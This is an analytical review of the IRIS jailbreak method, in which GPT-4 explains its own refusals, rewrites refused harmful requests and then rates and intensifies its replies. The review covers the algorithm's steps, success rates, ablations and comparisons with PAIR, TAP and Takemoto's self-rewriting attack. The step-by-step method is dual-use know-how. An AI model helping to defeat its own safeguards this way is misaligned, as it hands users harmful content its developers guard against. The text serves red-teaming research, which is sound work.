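# IRIS (Iterative Refinement Induced Self-Jailbreak): using GPT-4 to jailbreak itself

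## What is IRIS, and how does it work?

IRIS (Iterative Refinement Induced Self-Jailbreak) is an automated method for getting a large language model to write things its developer trained it to refuse. Ramesh, Dou and Xu (2024), at the Georgia Institute of Technology, introduced it in *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* and tested it mainly on GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading models. The same model is both the attacker and the target. It explains why it refused a request, rewrites the request until it stops refusing, and then makes its own answer more harmful.

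### Refusals, jailbreaks and who does what

Language models learn much from their training text that developers would rather not pass on to every user. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call what the model learns to avoid "restricted behaviors", such as aiding crime and creating misinformation. A model normally refuses requests for these behaviors, and in 2024 GPT-4's refusal was often one apologetic sentence.

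A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to produce restricted content. In Wei and colleagues' definition, the attacker starts from a prompt P that the model would refuse, submits a modified prompt P′, and succeeds if the reply is on topic for P. The last condition matters for any attack that rewrites the prompt, because a rewrite can drift so far from the original request that the model answers it without producing anything harmful, which doesn't count as a jailbreak.

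IRIS needs only black-box access, which means the attacker can send text and read replies but cannot see the model's weights or internal values. Anyone who pays to use a commercial model through its programming interface has this access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists "query access" among the capabilities an attacker may have. It treats jailbreaks as attacks by the system's ordinary user, rather than by a third party who plants instructions in a web page or email for the model to read.

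In an automated attack, an attacker model writes the prompts, a target model receives them, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a success. NIST describes automated red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in these terms and notes that it requires only query access to each model. In IRIS, the attacker and the target are the same model, and a word count serves as the judge that steers the attack while it runs. The success rates are based on a human annotator's judgments of the results, made afterwards.

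### Unreadable suffixes and fluent prompts

The automated attacks that drew most attention before IRIS worked quite differently. They use optimisation to find a string of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that makes a compliant reply more likely when added to the end of a harmful request. The search often aims for a reply that opens with a word like "Sure". It usually follows the model's gradients, which requires the weights, so attackers run it on an openly available model and then try the string on a closed one. This takes a lot of computing. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, put the budget of the best-known attack of this type at 513,000 model evaluations.

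What comes out is mostly gibberish, and gibberish is easy to spot with a quantity called perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model assigns probability $p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1})$ to each token given the tokens before it, then for a text $X$ of length $|X|$

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(X) = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1}).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Ordinary prose scores low, and a random-looking string of tokens scores very high. A perplexity filter scores each incoming prompt and flags any that score above a threshold.

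This filter works very well against optimised suffixes. When Jain and colleagues tested it on attacks against five small open models, at most 1% of the attack prompts got through. They also adapted the attack by adding low perplexity to the goals of the search, but the optimiser could not meet both goals at once. As they raised the weight on fluency, the attack soon did worse than the harmful request with no suffix. However, the filter also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts.

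None of this helps against IRIS because they set the threshold at the highest perplexity found among the plainly worded harmful requests in AdvBench, which is also the source of the 50 requests used to test IRIS. All of those requests therefore pass the filter. The filter detects odd wording rather than harmful intent, and prompts that GPT-4 writes in ordinary English have very low perplexity.

Later tests also found that perplexity filters catch gibberish better than fluent text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that a perplexity filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% caught 68.75% of unreadable token attacks on one Gemini model and 75% on another, but did poorly on attacks that a person could read. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran 100 fluent jailbreak prompts against six open models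 at five filter settings, and the filter flagged none of the 3,000 records. NIST points out that some optimisation attacks now limit perplexity too, so the distinction is not absolute, but it holds for the gibberish suffixes of 2023 and the fluent rewrites of IRIS.

### Two ideas

IRIS is one of a family of attacks in which one language model writes fluent prompts to use against another. Ramesh and colleagues compare it with the two best-known attacks of this kind, PAIR and TAP. IRIS adds two ideas to the approach.

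The first is the self-jailbreak: a model may be able to help defeat its own safeguards, and may get better at it as it becomes more capable. Writing a good jailbreak prompt takes some sense of what triggers a refusal and some skill at rephrasing, and a stronger model has more of both. (At least one earlier attack had also made the target rewrite its own refused prompts.)

The second idea is to refine the output as well as the prompt. Earlier attacks in the family keep revising the prompt until the answer is harmful enough. IRIS stops revising the prompt once the model gives any substantial answer, then refines that answer. The rewritten prompt therefore only has to produce a reply that the second stage can build on, even if that reply isn't harmful.

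### The algorithm step by step

The authors call the first stage Iterative Refinement and the second Rate+Enhance. In terms of what each step is for, a run goes like this:

1. Send the current prompt to the model. On the first pass this is the harmful request exactly as it stands.
2. Count the words in the reply. If there are fewer than 20, treat the reply as a refusal and go on to step 3. Otherwise leave the loop and go to step 5.
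3. Ask the same model to explain the refusal.
4. Ask it to rewrite the prompt so that it might get past the refusal, and return to step 1 with the new version. After N = 4 failed passes, give up.
5. Apply Rate+Enhance once: have the model rate the harmfulness of its reply from 1 to 5, and then write a version that would earn the highest rating. Return that version.

The authors set the sampling temperature to 1 during the loop, so the model's wording varies between runs on the same request, and the outcome can too. For Rate+Enhance, they switched to greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

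Step 3 asks the model to explain why the jailbreak prompt failed. Ramesh and colleagues include it because a well-aligned model such as GPT-4 tends to refuse immediately when asked directly to improve a failed prompt, and asking for an explanation first prevents this. The explanation may also help the model work out what to fix. Because the target is also the attacker, the attack has to get past its safety training twice, once to obtain the rewrite and once to obtain the answer, and the explanation is meant to help with the first. The pseudocode is consistent with their reason, since it never stores the explanation or passes it to the rewriting step. The explanation therefore presumably works just by appearing earlier in the conversation.

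The 20-word rule in step 2 is a very crude way to judge success, but it needs no call to a model, and it suited the models of the time, whose refusals were short and whose real answers were long. Its main error is to count long, harmless replies as successes, such as three careful paragraphs on the history of a dangerous substance or on why people should leave it alone. The authors give this as a reason for the second stage, Rate+Enhance, which makes mildly harmful answers more harmful and gives the attack another chance when the word count has let a harmless answer through.

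The algorithm returns the output of the last step, Rate+Enhance, without checking it, even if the model has refused. This is one reason why the success rates had to be based on human judgement.

The 20-word rule probably works less well on newer models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to move away from flat refusals, towards safe redirections and partial answers that leave out the actionable detail. Such replies can easily exceed 20 words. If IRIS were run on such a model, it would often exit the loop on the first pass with a harmless answer, and the attack would then depend entirely on Rate+Enhance. This is an inference from the two designs, and it would take an experiment to show how much it matters.

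### Counting the queries

A query here is one call to the model, and since IRIS uses one model for everything, the count is easy to work out from the pseudocode. A failed pass through the loop costs three queries: the attempt, the explanation and the rewrite. A successful pass costs one, because the loop stops as soon as the long reply arrives, and Rate+Enhance then adds one more. Success on pass $i$ therefore costs

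$$3(i-1) + 1 + 1 = 3i - 1$$

queries, which comes to 2, 5, 8 or 11. A run that fails on all four passes costs 12 and never reaches Rate+Enhance. (It also pays for a fourth rewrite that the algorithm never tries.) Ramesh and colleagues give the maximum as 3N + 1 = 13, which amounts to four failed passes plus Rate+Enhance. No route through the pseudocode does both, so 13 is a slightly loose upper bound. Nothing in the comparison with other methods hangs on the difference.

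The paper also reports that the attack used only one or two iterations over 80% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with its average of 6.7 queries per run on GPT-4. If 80% of those runs had ended by the second pass, at 5 queries or fewer, the average could not have exceeded 6.4, even if every other run had used the full 12. The 80% figure may pool GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 5.3 queries. Or the authors may have counted rewrites, so that "two iterations" means success on the third attempt, at 8 queries. The second explanation seems likelier because the paper describes the starting requests as ones that models always reject. If so, the first pass always fails and a successful run needs at least 5 queries. Either way, a typical run takes only a few calls, which anyone with an account could make in a few minutes.

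### Publication and disclosure

Ramesh and colleagues ran their GPT-4 experiments on 14 April 2024, attacking a version of GPT-4 Turbo dated 9 April. They posted the paper on 21 May and a revised version on 15 October, and it was published in November in the proceedings of EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing. In an earlier text, they had left out open-source models because they judged them unable to follow the algorithm's instructions well enough, but the final abstract reports success on Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights Meta had made public.

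Before publishing, the authors told OpenAI and Anthropic about their findings so that both companies could put initial mitigations in place. They warn that the exact prompts may therefore no longer work. They then published the full method, including the prompt wording, but shortened the sample outputs and blacked out illegal information. A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had also informed the companies, but they held back the prompts for their strongest attacks and described in general terms how they had built them.

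Ramesh and colleagues defend full release by arguing that other researchers had already documented jailbreaks under similar conditions, and that one more method added little risk because anyone could already use manual ones. They worried more about the dangers of future, larger models than about this attack, and hoped that publication would raise awareness and prompt work on defences. The point about manual methods is the weakest, because the paper's case for IRIS is that it runs automatically and cheaply, without the patience or skill that manual jailbreaking takes. The argument that publication helps defence is stronger, at least for the exact wording of the prompts. IRIS uses a single fixed set of templates, which Ramesh and colleagues say may be easy to detect. A company that has seen the templates can block them, but blocking the general procedure of explaining, rewriting and enhancing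 is much harder.

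## How often did IRIS succeed, and which step did the work?

IRIS got GPT-4 to produce harmful content for 98% of the requests Ramesh and colleagues tried, and GPT-4 Turbo for 92%. They also ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method to see how much it contributes. On GPT-4 Turbo, most of the success seems to come from the second stage, Rate+Enhance. The self-explanation named in the paper's title may also contribute, but no ablation tests it.

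### The headline rates

The main test used the AdvBench Subset, 50 harmful requests that Chao, Robey and colleagues selected to test their attack PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). The targets were the latest versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo as of April 2024, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09. Ramesh and colleagues used both through OpenAI's API without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation). An attack counted as successful if one human annotator judged that the final reply contained harmful content relevant to the original request.

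| Target | One run | Average queries | IRIS-2x | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 6.7 | 100% | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92% | 5.3 | 98% | 10.3 |

IRIS-2x makes two independent runs on each request and counts a success if either works. It will therefore score higher than a single run even though the attack itself is no better. If a run succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent runs succeeds with probability

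$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.92$, at least one of two independent runs would succeed 99.4% of the time, so the 98% on GPT-4 Turbo is about what we should expect from allowing a second try. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should not compare a single-try rate with an any-of-several rate as if they were the same, because they measure different quantities. For IRIS, the single-run figures are the more important ones to remember.

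A single run also contains several tries, since the loop can send up to four prompts at a temperature that makes the replies vary. Simply repeating a request can be surprisingly effective. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and their judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 AdvBench requests to a similar model 100 times each at an ordinary temperature, and a fairly strict judge found a success for half of them. Ramesh and colleagues report no control run that just resends the original request. But with only four tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try would get through about 4% of the time, so repetition alone can't account for much of a 98% success rate.

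On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, IRIS succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 Turbo and 95% with GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. The high success rates are therefore not limited to one list of 50 requests. However, JailbreakBench is not a completely fresh test, because the two lists overlap somewhat (both include a request for bomb-making instructions).

### How much can 50 requests tell us?

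On 50 requests, 98% is 49 successes and 92% is 46. The usual error bar for a percentage works badly with so few cases, and at 100% it shrinks to zero width, as if there were no uncertainty at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for $s$ successes on $n$ requests is

$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left(s + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 \pm z\sqrt{s(n-s)/n + \tfrac{1}{4}z^2}\right),$$

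with $z \approx 1.96$ for 95% confidence. This gives about 90% to 99.6% for GPT-4 and 81% to 97% for GPT-4 Turbo. Even the perfect score of IRIS-2x on GPT-4 is compatible with a true rate of 93%. The gap between the two models in a single run is three requests, which could easily be chance, so there's no good reason to think that GPT-4 was the easier target.

These intervals account only for chance in which requests were sampled, not for errors by the judge, a single in-house annotator. The annotator first labeled 30 training examples and agreed with Ramesh and colleagues on every one, which they take as a sign that the task is straightforward. It may be slightly harder than that, since three experts who labeled 100 replies for Chao and colleagues had 95% agreement.

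Still, occasional slips would not change the picture much. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of failures that the judge wrongly accepts. For a true rate of 80% to look like 98%, the annotator would have had to accept 90% of the failures, even without ever missing a real jailbreak.

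A bigger worry is that an answer counts as a success if it contains relevant harmful content, even if that content is inaccurate or useless. This matters little for a request to write a post encouraging drunk driving, because the text itself is the harm. It matters much more for a request to design a weapon, since a confident but useless answer can still count. So 98% is best read as the rate at which GPT-4 stopped refusing and wrote the kind of harmful content requested. The rate of practically useful answers may well be lower.

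Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can change measured success rates. In one attack they tested, the target model rewrites its own prompts, much as in the first stage of IRIS. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and on 4% when another model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. On Vicuna-7B, the rates were 98% and 64%. The study didn't check either judge against human ratings, and its targets were much weaker than GPT-4. But a search for refusal phrases is about as crude as the 20-word rule in IRIS, and Ramesh and colleagues were right to use a person for the final count.

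Replication would help with all of this, but *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did not include IRIS among the 30 published attacks it re-ran under settings matched to the original papers. The rates it measured differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, with extremes of 16 points below and 20 above. If IRIS's numbers reproduce about as well, its true success rates are high but could easily differ from the published ones by several points.

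### The Llama results

The final version of the paper adds four open models from Meta. IRIS succeeded on 18% of requests with Llama-3-8B, 44% with Llama-3-70B, 62% with Llama-3.1-8B and 94% with Llama-3.1-70B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Meta released the Llama 3 models in April 2024, a month before the first version of the paper, and Llama 3.1 in July. The paper's early judgement that open models were not capable enough was roughly right for Llama-3-8B but too sweeping for Llama-3-70B.

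The paper attributes the pattern to the models' ability to follow instructions. This makes sense, because IRIS requires its target to carry out several steps, and a weak model can fail at any of them through lack of ability rather than because it is safe. Success rates also rise with model size in both generations, and from the older generation to the newer one at both sizes.

General capability fits the pattern less well. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 42 benchmarks into a single capability score. Its *Llama 3.1-8B* page lists that model at 116, and its *Llama 3.1-70B* page lists a Meta model of April 2024, almost certainly Llama-3-70B, at 121. So Llama-3.1-8B seems to be less capable overall than Llama-3-70B, yet IRIS succeeded against it more often, at 62% compared with 44%. On 50 requests that is 31 successes compared with 22, which is suggestive but could still be chance.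 Following instructions is also a narrower skill than general capability, so the paper's explanation could still hold.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) covers more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, but success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. In IRIS, the same model is both attacker and target, so there is no capability gap. A stronger model is a better attacker but also a harder target, so it isn't obvious from these trends that the success rate should climb from 18% to 94%.

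The main rival explanation is that Meta trained the models differently. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta tuned its safety training to limit both violations of its safety policy and refusals of harmless prompts. It also found that models of different sizes could absorb different amounts of safety training, and it chose the data mix partly based on size. A model that has learned not to refuse borderline requests would be more likely to answer a request rewritten as fiction, for example, regardless of how well it follows instructions.

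Sorting the failures could separate the two explanations. If Llama-3-8B mostly produced useless rewrites, the problem was instruction following. If it mostly wrote good rewrites and then refused to answer them, safety training explains the difference. Attacking all four models with prompts from one fixed attacker could also separate the explanations. From the published rates, I would guess that both factors contributed, but I can't tell how much each did.

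### Which stage did the work?

Ramesh and colleagues tested the first stage, refinement, by leaving out Rate+Enhance and judging the reply that ended the loop. Over two independent trials, refinement alone succeeded on 68% of requests with GPT-4 and 54% with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 100% and 98% for IRIS-2x, which also had two trials. In a single trial, refinement alone would presumably succeed on between about 43% and 68% of requests with GPT-4, and between about 32% and 54% with GPT-4 Turbo. The lower figures assume that every request had the same chance of success, and the upper figures assume that some requests always worked and the rest never did.

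For the second stage, they kept Rate+Enhance but replaced the reply from the loop with one of three substitutes. The "safe" text was a harmless response to the harmful request, the "random" text was unrelated to the request, and the "reject" text was a fixed one-line refusal.

| Target | Refusal | Random text | Safe text | Full IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 44% | 50% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 4% | 8% | 14% | 86% |
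| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 32% | 74% | 80% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 82% | 84% | 92%* |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80%* |

\* With prompts refined on GPT-4 Turbo.

On the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, the one in the headline results, Rate+Enhance worked on 80% of requests when it started from a harmless answer and on 74% when it started from an unrelated text. The query restates the original harmful request along with the text to be rated, so it specifies the topic even when the text is unrelated. The rating task seems to act largely as a pretext, which was usually enough on this model. Refinement raised the success rate from 80% to 92%, or by six requests out of 50.

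Ramesh and colleagues describe this row incorrectly. They write that the model gave in at least 74% of the time when the text was not random, but 74% is the rate for the random text, and the low rate of 32% is for the refusal. Presumably they meant "when the text was not a refusal". The mistake matters a little because it suggests that the input has to be on topic, but the table shows that it hardly has to be.

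On GPT-4, both stages mattered. None of the substitutes exceeded 58%, compared with 98% for the full method. A rough calculation suggests that the stages also worked better together than two independent chances of success would. Suppose a run succeeds either because refinement already produces a harmful reply, which happens 43% to 68% of the time, or because Rate+Enhance then makes a harmless reply harmful, at the 50% rate for safe text. If the two chances were independent, the total would be 72% to 84%, well short of 98%. So Rate+Enhance probably found the harmless replies from refinement easier to make harmful than ordinary safe text. The same calculation for the April GPT-4 Turbo gives 86% to 91%, close to the observed 92%, so it shows no sign of this effect on that model.

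On the January version of GPT-4 Turbo, Rate+Enhance rarely worked with a substitute text, but full IRIS reached 86%, so the refined prompt was essential there. OpenAI's changes between January and April raised the safe-text rate from 14% to 80%. This is the paper's best evidence that changes within a single line of models can greatly affect these rates, which makes the training explanation for the Llama results more plausible.

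The authors call the explanation query crucial, but none of these experiments removes it so that the loop goes straight from refusal to rewrite. A simple test would be to run the same 50 requests without the explanation and count how often the model declines to help. The "self-explanation" in the title describes a step in the method, but its role in the method's success remains a hypothesis until someone runs this test.

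### Is there a self-jailbreak effect?

Ramesh and colleagues also claim that a model is especially good at jailbreaking itself, which they call the self-jailbreak effect. They took the final prompts that IRIS had refined on either GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, sent them to the other model, and had that model apply Rate+Enhance to its own reply. Success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 92% with its own prompts to 78% with GPT-4's, and success on GPT-4 fell from 98% with its own prompts to 76% with GPT-4 Turbo's.

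The drop on GPT-4 is 11 requests, too many to be due to chance. The drop on GPT-4 Turbo is seven, which is less certain. We should expect a drop even if models have no special insight into themselves. The loop stops when the model under attack gives a long reply, so each final prompt has already passed a test on that model but not on the other one. The first model also had up to four attempts, with a new prompt after each refusal, while the second model had one.

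Other attacks show similar losses on transfer, even when the target model didn't write the prompts. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) used a separate model, Vicuna-13B, to write all the prompts for its method, TAP. Of 42 prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 24 also worked on GPT-4, and of 45 that had worked on GPT-4, 29 worked on GPT-4 Turbo. These rates include only prompts that had already succeeded on one model, so their size can't be compared directly with the IRIS figures. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, found that several methods, including PAIR, succeeded more often on average on the models they were transferred to, which suggests that the new target's weakness can outweigh any advantage of prompts being fitted to the original target.

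The transferred prompts may also have contributed nothing on GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4's prompts had a 78% success rate there, but in the ablation table Rate+Enhance reached 80% from a safe text with no refined prompt. The second stage alone could therefore account for the 78%. The transferred prompts did seem to help on GPT-4, where their 76% success rate was well above the rates for the substitutes.

A fair test would select prompts the same way for both attackers. GPT-4 would run the whole loop against GPT-4 Turbo, with feedback from GPT-4 Turbo's actual refusals, and GPT-4 Turbo would attack itself with the same number of attempts. If the self-written prompts still succeeded more often, that would be a self-jailbreak effect. The existing experiment shows only that prompts selected on one model work less well on another.

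### Claude 3

IRIS did not work as a self-jailbreak on Anthropic's Claude 3 models. Ramesh and colleagues found the models robust to the refinement stage in a preliminary experiment, though they give no success rate for it. They therefore took prompts from the GPT-4 models and used Claude for the remaining steps. With prompts from GPT-4 Turbo, this succeeded on 80% of requests with Opus, then the most capable Claude model, and 92% with Sonnet. With prompts from GPT-4, it succeeded on 72% with Opus and 94% with Sonnet.

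So Claude would often answer a rewritten request that it would not help to write. Most likely, it resisted IRIS by refusing to do the attacker's rewriting, and was not much better than GPT-4 at recognising a disguised request from someone else. Such refusals protect a model against self-jailbreaking but do little against an attacker who can use a second model to rewrite the request.

The IRIS paper concludes that the Claude 3 models are susceptible to Rate+Enhance. This is clearly true of Sonnet. Rate+Enhance succeeded 84% of the time when it started from the safe text and 60% even when it started from the refusal, so the refined prompts, which another company's model had written, added little. Opus scored 0% on all three substitutes. Rate+Enhance worked on Opus only after one of those refined prompts had drawn out a suitable reply, so Opus is the paper's clearest case of the first stage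 being necessary.

All these targets date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models resist similar attacks much better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports success rates of 5% to 9% against three recent Claude models for TAP, the strongest attack it covers. Those rates are the share of individual attempts that succeeded, whereas the IRIS rates are the share of requests for which any attempt succeeded. If only the last of 20 attempts at a request worked, the success rate for that request would be 5% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

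## Was IRIS new, and was it better than PAIR and TAP?

IRIS needed far fewer calls than PAIR and TAP, and it probably succeeded more often against GPT-4. But Ramesh and colleagues did not run PAIR or TAP themselves, and several differences between the experiments favour IRIS. The first stage of IRIS was also less new than they suggest. Four months earlier, *All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) described a method that makes models rewrite harmful requests to get past their own safeguards, but that method has no equivalent of Rate+Enhance.

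### How PAIR and TAP work

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses separate models for the roles that IRIS combines. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge model scores whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the judge's score, reasons about how to improve the prompt, and writes a new one. The attacker has the whole history of the attack in its context, but the target receives only the current prompt.

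Long chains of revisions don't help PAIR much. Chao and colleagues found that most jailbreaks came on the first or second query of a chain, and that performance fell in chains longer than 50 queries because the attacker got stuck in a loop. So they run 30 chains in parallel, each with at most three prompts. The chains use three persuasion strategies, and role-play was by far the most effective. The example prompts in the IRIS paper also rely on fiction, so the two methods seem to find similar weaknesses.

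TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) turns PAIR's chain into a tree. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes four variations of each prompt still in play.
2. An evaluator model discards variations that no longer ask for the original content.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the attack.
4. If there is no jailbreak, the ten highest-scoring prompts go through to the next round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

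PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variation per prompt and no pruning. Mehrotra and colleagues removed each addition in turn to measure its effect. With GPT-4 as the judge, full TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with GPT-4 Turbo, using 22.5 target queries on average. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though they repeated the attack up to 40 times to compensate. Without the off-topic check, success fell to 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries. So branching accounts for most of the improvement in success rate, and pruning mainly reduces the number of queries.

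IRIS has neither branching nor pruning, so it never checks whether its prompts have drifted off topic. This seems to have caused little trouble, since Ramesh and colleagues report that the rewritten prompts always asked for the same harmful behaviour as the originals.

### Checking the published comparison

The IRIS paper gives these results for the three methods on the AdvBench Subset:

| Method | GPT-4 Turbo | Average queries | GPT-4 | Average queries |
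|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 92% | 5.3 | 98% | 6.7 |
| TAP | 76% | 22.5 | 74% | 28.8 |
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 | 60% | 39.6 |

The caption describes all the success rates as human evaluations. However, the figures for TAP and PAIR come from the TAP paper, which reports separate scores from GPT-4 and from human judges:

| Attack and target | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by humans |
|---|---|---|
| TAP on GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 76% |
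| PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 58% |
| TAP on GPT-4 | 90% | 74% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 60% | 60% |

Ramesh and colleagues used scores judged by humans for TAP, but for PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo they used the score judged by GPT-4. This looks like a copying mistake. With PAIR's human-judged score of 58%, IRIS's lead over PAIR on that model shrinks from 48 percentage points to 34, which is still large.

The human scores also come from different people. Mehrotra and colleagues labeled the TAP and PAIR answers without knowing which method had produced each one, while a single annotator judged the IRIS answers. Any difference in how strictly they judged could have favored IRIS or the other two methods.

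TAP's scores on GPT-4 suggest a weakness in its design. GPT-4 classified 45 of the 50 attacks as successful and the human judges 37, so the humans must have rejected at least eight that GPT-4 had accepted. TAP stops as soon as its evaluator reports a success, so in those cases it stopped too early. The word count in IRIS also passes some failed attacks, but Rate+Enhance gives them another chance to succeed, so some of IRIS's lead over TAP may come from recovering better from its judge's errors.

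The two papers also attacked different versions of GPT-4 Turbo, though both used the same version of GPT-4, gpt-4-0613. TAP and PAIR attacked a November 2023 preview of Turbo, while IRIS attacked the April 2024 release. We don't know how IRIS would have done on the November version. It succeeded on 86% of requests with the January version, which would cut its lead over TAP from 16 points to 10. If the November version was more like January's than April's, the comparison overstates IRIS's lead.

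The GPT-4 results are therefore the better guide. On GPT-4, IRIS succeeded on 12 more of the 50 requests than TAP, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On GPT-4 Turbo, it led by eight requests, which is statistically borderline even before considering the different versions.

Another difference, in reply length, almost certainly favours IRIS. Mehrotra and colleagues limited the target's replies to 150 tokens, or a little over 100 words, whereas IRIS prompts the target for a long answer in its last step. A short reply can end before it reaches anything harmful, especially if it starts by setting up a story. No experiment measures how many successes TAP and PAIR lost because of this limit.

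### IRIS's advantage in calls is larger than it looks

The query counts are biased against IRIS. The averages for TAP and PAIR include only calls to the target model. IRIS also uses the target as the attacker, so its averages include every call.

We can work out a lower bound on the total for the other two. Every prompt that PAIR sends to the target also takes one call to write it and one to judge the answer, so PAIR makes at least three calls per target query. TAP makes at least four, because it also checks whether each prompt is on topic. (It makes more when it discards prompts.) On GPT-4, this gives at least

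$$39.6 \times 3 \approx 119 \text{ calls for PAIR} \quad\text{and}\quad 28.8 \times 4 \approx 115 \text{ for TAP},$$

compared with 6.7 for IRIS. On GPT-4 Turbo, the totals are at least 141 for PAIR and 90 for TAP, compared with 5.3. IRIS therefore used about a seventeenth as many calls as TAP on both models, rather than about a quarter as the published table suggests.

Some of the calls in TAP and PAIR were cheaper, however, because their attacker was Vicuna-13B, a small open model, while every IRIS call went to GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. But IRIS needed fewer calls whether we count all of them or only those to the target, so its efficiency is the best-supported part of the comparison.

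### Was it the self-attack or just a better attacker?

Vicuna-13B was also much less capable than the GPT-4 models that wrote the prompts in IRIS. IRIS therefore differs from PAIR and TAP in at least three ways: it has a stronger attacker, it uses the same model as attacker and target, and it adds Rate+Enhance. The table doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the results.

A more capable attacker isn't always better. In tests by Chao and colleagues, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna-13B on 88% of requests with Mixtral (another open model) as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna itself and only 69% with GPT-3.5. They suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and because its output was harder to get into the right format.

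Takemoto's experiments suggest that PAIR does much better when GPT-4 attacks itself. Takemoto ran PAIR on the same 50 requests with the target model as its own attacker, and it succeeded on 88% of them against gpt-4-1106-preview, the November version. Takemoto calls this model GPT-4, while Mehrotra and colleagues call it GPT-4 Turbo. With Vicuna as the attacker, PAIR had succeeded against the same model on 58% of requests as judged by humans, and 44% as judged by GPT-4.

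Takemoto used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and a lenient judge could explain some of the increase. But he allowed only 25 attempts per request, while PAIR had averaged 47.1 queries in the earlier test. The 88% is close to what IRIS achieved on later versions of GPT-4 Turbo, so much of IRIS's lead over PAIR may come from its choice of attacker, although PAIR would still have needed more calls.

### Takemoto's earlier self-attack

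Takemoto's method starts by having GPT-3.5 reword the request neutrally, to add variety. The target then tones down the wording while keeping the meaning, and answers the new version in a separate query. If the judge rejects the answer, the target tones the request down again, up to five times. The process can restart from up to five different rewordings, for up to 25 attempts.

IRIS relies on the explanation step to get the model's help with the rewrite, while Takemoto presents the rewrite as ordinary editing. The IRIS paper doesn't cite Takemoto. The idea of turning GPT-4 against itself is older than both, as Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 2023 blog post titled *You can use GPT-4 to create prompt injections against GPT-4*.

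On a broader set of forbidden questions, Takemoto reports a success rate of 85.4% on GPT-4, and successful attacks took 3.1 iterations on average. PAIR, again with GPT-4 attacking itself, reached 84.6% in 3.5 iterations, so the two methods were effectively tied. The GPT-4 score in each of the 13 categories is a multiple of ten, which suggests that he tested only ten questions per category. If so, his method succeeded on one more question than PAIR did.

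These rates aren't comparable with the 98% for IRIS, because many of the questions were much milder, such as requests for legal opinions or help with political lobbying. GPT-4 answered 46.9% of the questions at least once when Takemoto sent them unchanged up to 25 times. The questions about illegal activity are a better test of the attack, because GPT-4 answered none of them without one. Takemoto's method succeeded on 70% of these and PAIR on 50%.

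Takemoto also ran a better test of the self-jailbreak effect than the transfer experiment in the IRIS paper. He ran the full loop against each target, changing only which model toned down the requests:

| Model rewriting the request | Success on GPT-3.5 | Success on Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.1% |
| Gemini-Pro | 65.1% | 83.3% |

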